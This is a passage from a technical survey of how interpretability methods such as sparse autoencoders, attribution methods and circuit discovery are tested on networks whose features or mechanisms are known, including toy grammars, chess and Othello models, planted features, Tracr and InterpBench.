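| `7` | −1 | 0 |

Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of the first layer, with between one and eight latents per dimension. They inspected the latents by hand, wrote an explanation for each promising one, and measured how well it correlated with the latent's activity:

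| Language | Explanation of the latent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | depth is 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Expr | exactly one more expression is needed | 0.972 |
| English | the word is a verb | 0.964 |
| English | the word is an adjective | 0.985 |
| English | the word is an adverb | 0.999 |
| English | the word is a conjunction | 0.932 |

Other Dyck-2 latents linked partners, in that their value at an opening bracket determined their value at the matching closing bracket.

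The Expr latent is the most impressive of these. Picking out the same positions without counting would take a much more complicated algorithm, so the latent is good evidence that the network counts. The part-of-speech latents are less surprising, because each word in this grammar has only one part of speech, so a latent for adjectives only has to respond to ten particular words. The table lists successes and doesn't show what share of all latents had a clear meaning.

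### Sensitivity to the training set-up

To measure how much an SAE preserves, Menon and colleagues replaced the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and let the network generate text. The table shows the percentage of valid strings, averaged over SAE sizes and sparsity settings:

| Normalisation | Sparsity | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L1 | 0.01 | 33.31 | 0.29 |
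| None | top-k | 49.27 | 99.88 | 92.46 |
| Input and decoder, with a learned offset | L1 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 1.13 |
| Input and decoder, with a learned offset | top-k | 3.48 | 69.14 | 50.12 |
| Input only | L1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Input only | top-k | 50.02 | 99.76 | 80.79 |
| Input and reconstruction | L1 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Input and reconstruction | top-k | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Top-k did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but it also failed when the reconstruction was normalised. Locatello and colleagues had found similar sensitivity in methods for images. These figures are averages, so a low one means that most settings failed, not all. Menon and colleagues write that L1 consistently failed to produce interpretable latents, yet they also list an interpretable L1 latent, which marks the last token of an expression with a correlation of 0.984.

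### Clamping a latent

The team tested for causal effects by "clamping" one latent, which means fixing it at a chosen value at every token. The values ranged from −v to v, where v was the latent's largest absolute value in a sample of strings.

In Expr, they gave the network unfinished strings and clamped the latent for "exactly one more expression" to −v, 0 or v. If the network relied on this latent, either v or −v, depending on its sign, should make it stop after one expression. The four printed examples needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the network wrote exactly that many at all three values. In English, clamping the adjective latent barely changed the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

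The network must still use the count, since it could not have completed the strings correctly without it. Everything the second layer receives comes from the reconstruction, so other latents must carry the count, or enough information about the tokens for the second layer to recompute it. Jiang found the same ambiguity in ablations of probe directions. But the result shows that a correlation of 0.972 is not enough to establish what a latent does.

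### A loss that rewards causal effects

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the training loss. Let g be everything from the latents to the network's output scores, and let z and z′ be the latents for two tokens in the same string. The new term is the mean squared difference between

g(λz + (1 − λ)z′) and λg(z) + (1 − λ)g(z′),

where λ is now a random number between 0 and 1. If the latents are halfway between those of two tokens, the output should be halfway as well. Each token is paired with the one whose latents are closest to its own, which keeps the changes small.

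With this term, clamping had the effects the grammar predicts. Raising the adjective latents produced more nouns, in a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective, and raising the verb latents produced fewer verbs. Some of these tests clamped several latents for the same part of speech together, so they are not entirely comparable with the earlier ones.

Grammaticality fell sharply as soon as the mix of words changed. Menon and colleagues take this as a sign that correlated features are hard to separate. However, the clamp applied at every token, as if every word were an adjective, so a successful intervention should produce a run of nouns.

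The method found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but none for the other parts of speech and none in Dyck-2 or Expr. The new term is zero if g is linear, so it favours features that affect the output in a simple way. The words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb depend only on that word's part of speech, while those that can follow a noun depend on whether it is the subject or the object, which the network has to compute with attention. Matching brackets and counting expressions also need attention. The loss therefore worked where the network had the least to compute, and Menon and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

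### Assumptions about the shape of a concept

The choice of SAE matters partly because each design suits concepts with a particular geometry. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives that geometry from the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Top-k latents compete with one another, so their regions can have more complicated shapes, but fixing k means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

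Hindupur and colleagues score a latent as a detector for a concept. Precision P is the share of the latent's activations for which the concept is present, and recall R is the share of the concept's occurrences for which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In a two-dimensional test that treated clusters of points as concepts, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that a straight line could not separate. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, Top-k autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

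The team also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two restrictions. It compares an activation with a set of learned reference points and activates the latents for the nearest ones, without fixing how many.

They then trained a two-layer transformer on Menon and colleagues' English grammar. The parts of speech formed clusters of different dimensions in its activations. Top-k needed a different k for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%. SpaDE's best latents had a perfect F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech.

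This supports the theory, but the test favours SpaDE, because a word has only one part of speech and a method based on distance handles such mutually exclusive concepts well. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only such concepts, whereas depth and stack top both have a value at every position. Hindupur and colleagues also did not clamp any latents in this experiment, so a latent with a perfect F1 score could still have no causal effect. The theory also does not fully explain why L1 did so badly for Menon and colleagues. In the test with clusters of different dimensions, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed nearly all the clusters well, so poorly chosen settings may have been part of the problem.

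### Chess and Othello boards

Board games provide many more known variables than these grammars. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each of two networks: the Othello network from Li and colleagues, and a network of the same design that had learned chess from 16 million human games. For every square and every type of piece, they asked whether that piece was on that square, which gives 768 yes-or-no properties in chess and 128 in Othello.

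They used two scores. Coverage takes the highest F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property and averages these over all the properties:

coverage = average over properties g of maxᵢ F1(zᵢ, g).

Board reconstruction allows latents to work together. On 1,000 games, the team recorded which properties held at least 95% of the time when a given latent was active. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece whenever any latent associated with it was active, and computed the F1 score of the whole predicted board. The best results were:

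| Score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the latents depend on what the network learned, and not just on the list of moves. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the SAEs often split a property among several latents. Suppose one latent is active when a knight is on f3 early in the game, and another when a knight is there later. If each covers half the cases without false alarms, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is only 0.67, even though together they identify the knight every time. This split is a problem for a researcher who wants to remove the knight from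 the network's representation by switching off a single latent, but not for one who only wants to read the board.

When the features aren't known, researchers generally judge an SAE by how many latents are active and how well the network performs on the reconstructed activations. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents were equally good by these measures, but the larger ones did better on both board scores, coverage and reconstruction.

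Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties they thought to list. They also took activations only from just before white's moves, which avoids the "mine" and "yours" problem that had complicated the Othello probes. SAEs may also work less well on board games such as Othello than on text, because they assume sparsity. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that features in an Othello network were active far more often than those in language models. In the Othello network's late MLPs, the average number of active features approached 128, the full width of the network.

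### Planting the features

A researcher who wants a complete list of true features can leave out the network and generate the activations directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build each one as

h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ + b,

where the f's are 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and, on average, only 34 of the coefficients c are above zero. So many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another slightly, a condition known as superposition. Some features are common and others rare, and some tend to occur together. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is, and never together with "bird".

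Their main score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). A matching algorithm pairs latents one-to-one with true features to maximize total cosine similarity, and the MCC is the average similarity of the pairs. They also compute each latent's F1 score for its closest feature, and the share of latents whose closest feature is not shared with another latent, which falls if several latents split one feature.

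Splitting is only one way to go wrong. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features tends to merge them, which researchers call hedging. Suppose feature f₁ has a latent and f₂ does not, both have strength 1, and f₂ is present in a fraction q of the cases where f₁ is. The vector that minimises the average squared error whenever f₁ is active is

f₁ + qf₂.

If q is 0.5 and the features are perpendicular, the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with f₁, and the latent adds half of f₂ even when f₂ is absent.

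In a hierarchy, a specific feature can also absorb a general one. Let p be the direction for "animal" and c the direction for "dog", again perpendicular and with strength 1. A dog produces the activation p + c. The correct solution uses two latents and has an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent with direction (p + c)/√2 and strength √2 reconstructs the activation just as well, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The L1 penalty therefore favors switching off the "animal" latent whenever there is a dog. That latent then looks like a detector for animals but misses every dog, which lowers its recall. The "dog" latent is active exactly when there is a dog, so its F1 score would be perfect, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with c, so the MCC would not be.

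### What the planted features revealed

Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few hundred latents must produce a reasonable reconstruction without the others, had the highest average F1 score, but it was only about 0.88. Ordinary supervised probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision.

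Reconstruction was a poor guide to quality. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed them best but had low MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations even better but matched the true features less well, because it used accidental overlaps between directions.

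Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model, because the features here really are linear directions, as SAEs assume. This argument holds only if the data are no harder than a language model's activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a language model with two billion parameters, but acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings. They recommend only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, which makes some merging almost inevitable. They consider this realistic, since SAEs for language models also probably have too few latents.

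However, having too few latents cannot be the whole explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. When every feature was equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9% of the features, while three other designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, Top-k recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

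This test is severe because it uses only 100 dimensions. Overlap between neighbouring directions grows roughly as √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions, so it is about two and a half times as large here as in SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka did best in SynthSAEBench but was among the designs that failed here. As Hindupur and colleagues' theory would suggest, a ranking on one kind of planted data may not hold on another.

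### Checking the scores themselves

Researchers usually compare language-model SAEs using SAEBench, a collection of indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recreates three of these scores on planted features to see whether they rank SAEs correctly. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important to one concept's probe and checks that the probes for related concepts still work. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents linked to gender are removed.

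The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the MCC across the SAEs in the test, where 1 means an identical ranking:

| Score | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the planted features. With ten latents, the usual setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing was more reliable but could not distinguish good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, almost all the SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

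Some of these problems also appear on real activations. Chanin trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B, and their TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Two of SAEBench's other scores require real text or a real language model, so planted features can't be used to check them.

### Which failures recur in language models

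All these settings, including language models, show both a gap between SAEs and supervised probes and a mismatch between reconstruction and quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that on SAEBench, too, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the mismatch, by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with part of each SAE fixed at or close to its random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder, and a third kept the decoder directions at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on automated ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

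This is strong evidence against relying on the scores, but it doesn't prove that SAEs learn nothing. The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. The chess and Othello comparison randomized the network rather than the SAE, so this result doesn't conflict with those scores. Nobody has tried adding the frozen SAEs to that comparison, which would be useful.

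L1 autoencoders failed almost completely in Menon and colleagues' experiments, but they worked reasonably well on the board games and had the best MCC of any design in SynthSAEBench when the strength of each feature varied widely.

Latents without causal effects are a more complicated case. Menon and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies in which clamping did work on language models. In one, raising a latent for Arabic made a small model more likely to write Arabic. In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the question on a much larger scale. They studied latents that respond to a single word or its variants, because the text itself then shows whether the latent is right. Their ablation subtracts the latent's contribution,

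h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ,

and measures the change in the output score for that word. Across seven combinations of language model and SAE, with 208 layers in total, the score fell significantly more than with comparable control latents in 178 layers.

Ablating a latent typically had a small effect. More than half of the latents responded to ordinary nouns, and ablating one of these lowered the word's score by an average of 0.063. Only 13% of them changed the score by more than 0.1. For latents that responded to numbers, the average drop was 0.522. Ablations in late layers affected the word's score most, while those in early layers disrupted the following layers more.

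The effect also varied between families of SAEs. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word stayed near its previous rank after 96–98% of ablations, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. With GemmaScope, the word stayed near its rank after 62–71% of ablations on two models and 91% on a third. LlamaScope and GemmaScope were trained on different language models, which could explain some of the difference. But Cho and colleagues also found differences between SAEs for the same model, and the method of enforcing sparsity did not explain them. The sensitivity to training that Menon and colleagues saw in small networks therefore seems to extend to causal effects in large ones.

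These findings are compatible with Menon and colleagues' clamping results because the two studies used different standards. Cho and colleagues chose latents whose directions resemble the word's own embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. Such directions usually raise the word's output score too, so subtracting one is likely to lower that score almost automatically, especially in the last layers. The team checked this against controls with equally close embeddings, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. Still, the test shows that a latent for "the" affects the score for "the", whereas Menon and colleagues asked whether a latent for adjectives affects what comes after an adjective. An equivalent test in a language model would ablate the latent for "the" and check whether a noun becomes less likely to follow.

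## Networks whose mechanism is written, compiled or trained in

Planted features give researchers a complete list of true directions, but no network computes anything with them. To test whether a method can explain a computation, researchers need a network with a known mechanism, whether handwritten, compiled or trained in. Training produces the most natural weights, but researchers can be least sure that a trained network uses the intended mechanism.

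### Four handwritten networks

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, chose every weight of four small networks by hand. They are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that updates a memory, the cell state c, at each step:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ.

Here gₜ is the new information, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates fₜ and iₜ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new information to add.

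The simplest network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It has one unit, and its gates stay at 1, so the cell state is a counter that rises by a fixed amount v for each a and falls by v for each b.

Two of the networks use different methods to decide whether a string contains one of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, where the second symbol can come anywhere after the first. One network uses seven counters. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's seen so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair. After `aaabbc`, the counters stand at 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, in multiples of v. The other network simulates a finite-state machine, with one unit for each combination of a state and the latest symbol.

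The last network predicts the next closing bracket in a string with two bracket types. It keeps the open brackets in a stack of limited size.

Hao applied five attribution methods to these networks:

- **Occlusion** replaces a symbol's input vector with zeros and measures the change in the output.
- **Saliency** takes the gradient of the output with respect to the symbol's input vector.
- **Gradient × input** multiplies that gradient by the input values.
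- **Integrated gradients** does the same, but averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly, so Hao could say in advance which symbols should get a high score. On the bracket task, for example, the last unclosed bracket should score highest. Only gradient × input and integrated gradients fully met these expectations, and only on the counting task.

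To compare the methods numerically, Hao took strings that contained at least one of the four pairs, deleted the symbol with the highest score, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair was left. A good method needs few deletions. The table shows the average share of the string deleted:

| Method | Network with counters | Network with a finite-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
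| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random deletion | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

The two networks classify every string identically, but integrated gradients did nearly as well as possible on one and barely better than chance on the other. Hao points out that researchers usually don't know whether a trained network counts or simulates a machine, so they can't tell whether their attribution method suits it.

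### Why the attribution methods failed

Knowing the weights let Hao trace most of the failures to a cause. Saliency gave every symbol in the counting task a score of zero. The input vector has one entry for a and one for b, and the gradients for these entries are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the method adds them up.

On the bracket network, all three gradient methods gave zero everywhere, while LRP identified the matching bracket. To find the top of its stack, this network feeds a very large positive or negative number into the tanh function, which is almost flat there (the unit is "saturated"). A tiny change in the input therefore has practically no effect on the output, although replacing the bracket would change the output completely.

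Occlusion failed for a different reason. It replaces a symbol with a vector of zeros, which affects the two networks differently. In the network with counters, the zeros add nothing to any counter, so the effect is the same as deleting the symbol. In the network with a finite-state machine, the zeros send the machine back to its starting state.

Some of these failures are debatable. On `acb`, LRP gave no score to the `a` in the network with counters. Hao counts this as an error because the `a` belongs to the pair. But the `a` doesn't change any of the three counters used to compute the output, so giving it no score is a defensible description of the last step. Hao's expectations were based partly on the task, even though the mechanism was available.

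Handwritten weights can also be more extreme than trained ones. In the counting network, LRP gave no score to the opening part of a string if that part contained equal numbers of a's and b's. Hao tested whether softening the gates would help. With the gates nearly at 1, LRP gave no score to such openings in 99.8% of test strings. With slightly softer gates, this fell to 22.0%, and the network was still perfectly accurate. A method can therefore fail on a handwritten network because of how its weights were chosen, not because of the algorithm it carries out.

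### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Setting weights by hand becomes impractical for larger networks. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language for writing programs that a transformer could run. The three researchers had earlier extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, and they wanted a comparable abstract model for transformers.

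A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, which together correspond to an attention head, move information between positions. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks which positions each position should read from, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. The language has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

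Weiss and colleagues rewrote Bhattamishra and colleagues' handmade network for Shuffle-2 as a short RASP program. They were also the first to show that transformers can recognise Dyck-k for every k.

Their compiler worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but it didn't supply the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that does. It builds a graph of the program's operations, determines which values each operation can produce, and translates each one into an MLP or an attention head. It then arranges these parts in layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

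Their main example is a program called frac_prevs. At each position, it computes the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles this into a transformer with two layers and a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs. On the input `x a x c`, the network works as follows:

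1. The attention in the first layer does nothing. It is there only because each layer has to begin with attention.
2. The MLP in the first layer checks each token and writes 1 for x and 0 for anything else, so is_x becomes 1, 0, 1, 0.
3. The attention in the second layer spreads its weight evenly over the current position and all earlier ones. It averages is_x over them and writes the result to frac_prevs.
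4. The MLP in the second layer does nothing, and the network outputs frac_prevs.

| Position | Token | is_x | Average computed by the second layer's attention | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1/1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | (1 + 0)/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | x | 1 | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | c | 0 | (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 | 1/2 |

A circuit-discovery method should therefore keep the first MLP and the second layer's attention, and discard the other two parts.

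### Testing circuit discovery on compiled networks

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested their algorithm ACDC on two Tracr networks in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. One network ran frac_prevs, and the other reversed a list.

ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. For each edge, it replaces the activation that passes along the edge with one from a second, "corrupted" input. Let G be the full network, H the part that remains so far, and D(G‖H) the average difference between their outputs. ACDC removes an edge for good if

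D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ.

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues scored the method across many thresholds by plotting the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept and measuring the area under the curve (AUC). A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

They also tested ACDC on three circuits that other researchers had found by hand in trained language models. One circuit completes the documentation of a Python function. Another completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The third performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means naming the person who receives something, as in Sutter and colleagues' sentence about Juana and Kristi. The table compares corrupted activations with zeros:

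| Circuit | Origin of the network | AUC with corrupted activations | AUC with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| frac_prevs | compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal | compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Python documentation | trained | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Later year | trained | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | trained | 0.869 | 0.539 |

With zeros, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly but did worse on all three trained ones. A researcher who had tuned ACDC on Tracr networks alone would have chosen the wrong setting for language models. (The score of 0.200 may exaggerate the failure, because the team joined the points on the curve pessimistically.)

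Setting activations to zero probably works so well on Tracr networks because each variable has its own dimensions, so some can be removed without disturbing others. Activations from a corrupted input can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted run because ACDC otherwise missed the components that depend only on position.

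The scores for the trained networks are less certain because people found the reference circuits by hand. Gupta and colleagues later checked the IOI circuit in GPT-2 and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some components inside it.

### What compiled networks lack

Most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero. No two variables share a dimension, so the network has no superposition and gives a method for separating overlapping features nothing to separate. Anyone who knows the labels can read each variable directly from the residual stream, as in the table for frac_prevs.

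Lindner and colleagues regard passing tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for interpretability methods. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) similarly argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's simpler ones, though the reverse need not hold. They consider compiled networks suitable for testing methods but not for developing them.

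With corrupted activations, ACDC did well on three trained networks and badly on two compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues had already noted that some methods might rely on properties that only real networks have. A failure on a compiled network is therefore a reason to look for the cause, but not enough to reject the method.

Two compiled networks are also a very small sample. Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled 121, compiled from programs that range from simple changes to each element to algorithms with 43 RASP operations. They asked GPT-4 to write the programs and checked each one on 1,000 inputs, both as a program and as a compiled transformer. Only 49 were correct, so they wrote the other 72 by hand.

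Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic. They trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, so that the compressed network would match the original's output and its activations in every layer. For frac_prevs, they could cut 14 dimensions to six without losing accuracy. With eight dimensions, is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept their own dimensions, the position variables overlapped, and tokens that the task doesn't need, such as a and c, disappeared. This is the sort of superposition that researchers expect in trained networks.

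But compression could also change the mechanism. Another program sorts a list by computing each item's target position. The compiled network stores this position as a category, with one dimension for each possible value. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its activations no longer closely matched those of the compiled network. It seemed to store the position as a single number instead. The source program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network, even though training had rewarded similarity to the compiled network at every layer.

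### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built their InterpBench collection by training new transformers to follow the circuits of compiled ones. They started from interchange intervention training, an existing method that uses interchange interventions in the training loss.

Let H be the compiled network and L the new one. The researcher decides in advance which part of L should do the work of each part V of H, and calls this part Π(V). In InterpBench, an attention head in H corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of L, and an MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer. Let swap(M, b, s, V) be the output of network M on the base input b when V takes the value it has on the source input s. The interchange loss is

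Σ loss( swap(H, b, s, V), swap(L, b, s, Π(V)) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. It is zero if the same swap always has the same effect in both networks.

This loss has a loophole, because it never intervenes on the parts of L that correspond to nothing in H. Gupta and colleagues illustrate it with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the circuit node computes 3x, the other two compute x + 1 and 1 − x, and the network adds all three together. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 4:

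| Intervention | Sum | Output | Output if only the circuit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 + 2 + 0 | 5 | 5 |
| swap the circuit node | 12 + 2 + 0 | 14 | 14 |
| swap the node that computes x + 1 | 3 + 5 + 0 | 8 | 5 |

The network passes the only test that the interchange loss applies, shown in the second row. But the two other nodes also depend on x and contribute the 2 that the circuit node leaves out. Because their dependence on x cancels, the test does not detect it.

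To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues added a strictness loss:

Σ loss( y_b, swap(L, b, s, U) ),

where y_b is the correct output for the base input and U is a part of L outside the circuit. Swapping such a part should make no difference, so the 8 in the last row would now count as an error. A third term rewards correct outputs when there is no intervention. They call the whole procedure strict interchange intervention training (SIIT).

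The strictness loss permits constant contributions from nodes outside the circuit. If both outside nodes always output 1, the network still computes 3x + 2, and replacing either node's output with its output on another input changes nothing. But the circuit node alone computes only 3x.

### How well the circuits hold up

Gupta and colleagues trained 16 such networks for their main evaluation. On held-out inputs, every swap inside the circuit had the same effect as in the compiled network, and swaps outside it almost never changed the output. When they left out the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects, as expected from the 3x + 2 example.

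Gupta and colleagues then tried ablations that the networks had not encountered in training. Replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average over many inputs also had little or no effect, but replacing it with zeros often had an effect. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing one such component could change every output. Constant contributions from these components would explain the difference, since averaging preserves them and zeroing removes them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

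A harder test replaced all the outside components with their averages at once. The 14 networks that choose between categories still gave the right answer 63–100% of the time. For the network trained to run frac_prevs, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value. About 84% stayed within 0.25, a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many components together pushes the activations beyond their normal range. But if every outside component were constant, replacing any number of them with their averages would change nothing, so at least some must vary between inputs or positions. The training procedure may have allowed this because it swapped only one outside component at a time. If two components carry the same information and either is enough, swapping one has no effect.

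The team also closed this gap for later networks. The revised strictness loss selects each outside component with a probability of one half and swaps all the selected components together.

These results weaken the claim that InterpBench circuits are known. Swap tests give strong evidence that each circuit component performs its assigned function, but the evidence that the circuit produces the output alone is weaker. If a discovery method includes a component from outside the circuit, the benchmark counts it as an error, even though that component may contribute to the output.

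### How realistic the networks are

To check how realistic their networks were, Gupta and colleagues also trained transformers on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For frac_prevs, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 between the ordinary and compiled networks and 0.16 between the ordinary and SIIT networks.

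They also ran the circuit discovery method ACDC on the networks at many thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their average outputs, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracies correlated at 0.80 between the SIIT and ordinary networks, and at 0.57 between the compiled and ordinary networks. Circuits were also usually harder for ACDC to find in the SIIT networks than in the compiled ones.

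This is good evidence that SIIT networks are more realistic than Tracr's. But the ordinary networks in this comparison were small transformers that had each learned one short algorithm, so it provides little evidence about how closely either type resembles a language model.

### Ranking the discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues then used the 16 networks to compare ACDC with four other methods. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many, and a variant does the same for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much swapping each edge would change the output, which is much faster than trying every swap. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points to make the estimate more accurate.

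The table compares each method's AUC with ACDC's. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen score for ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen score for the other method, so 0.5 means no difference:

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
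| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC was clearly better than EAP and than subnetwork probing on components. Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison on five circuits had not settled whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

The other two results are less clear. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC, but they only failed to detect a difference on 16 tasks (p = 0.099). The advantage over subnetwork probing on edges is statistically significant but very small.

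Its significance also depends on the choice of test. The paper names the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent, but the reported p-values match a test that compares the methods task by task, which is reasonable here. With the reported effect sizes, the Mann–Whitney test would give a p-value of about 0.02 for subnetwork probing on components and about 0.7 for subnetwork probing on edges.

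More seriously, the training procedure may have influenced the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave the right answer. This could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, did badly. Hao's handwritten networks had the same problem, and there, too, integrated gradients handled saturation better than gradient × input did. EAP might do much better in networks with larger gradients.

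Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst case and argue that a method that fails on such small networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. The small gradients make this less certain, since a method may fail because of how researchers produced the network, as with ACDC on the Tracr networks.

### The wider collection and its limits

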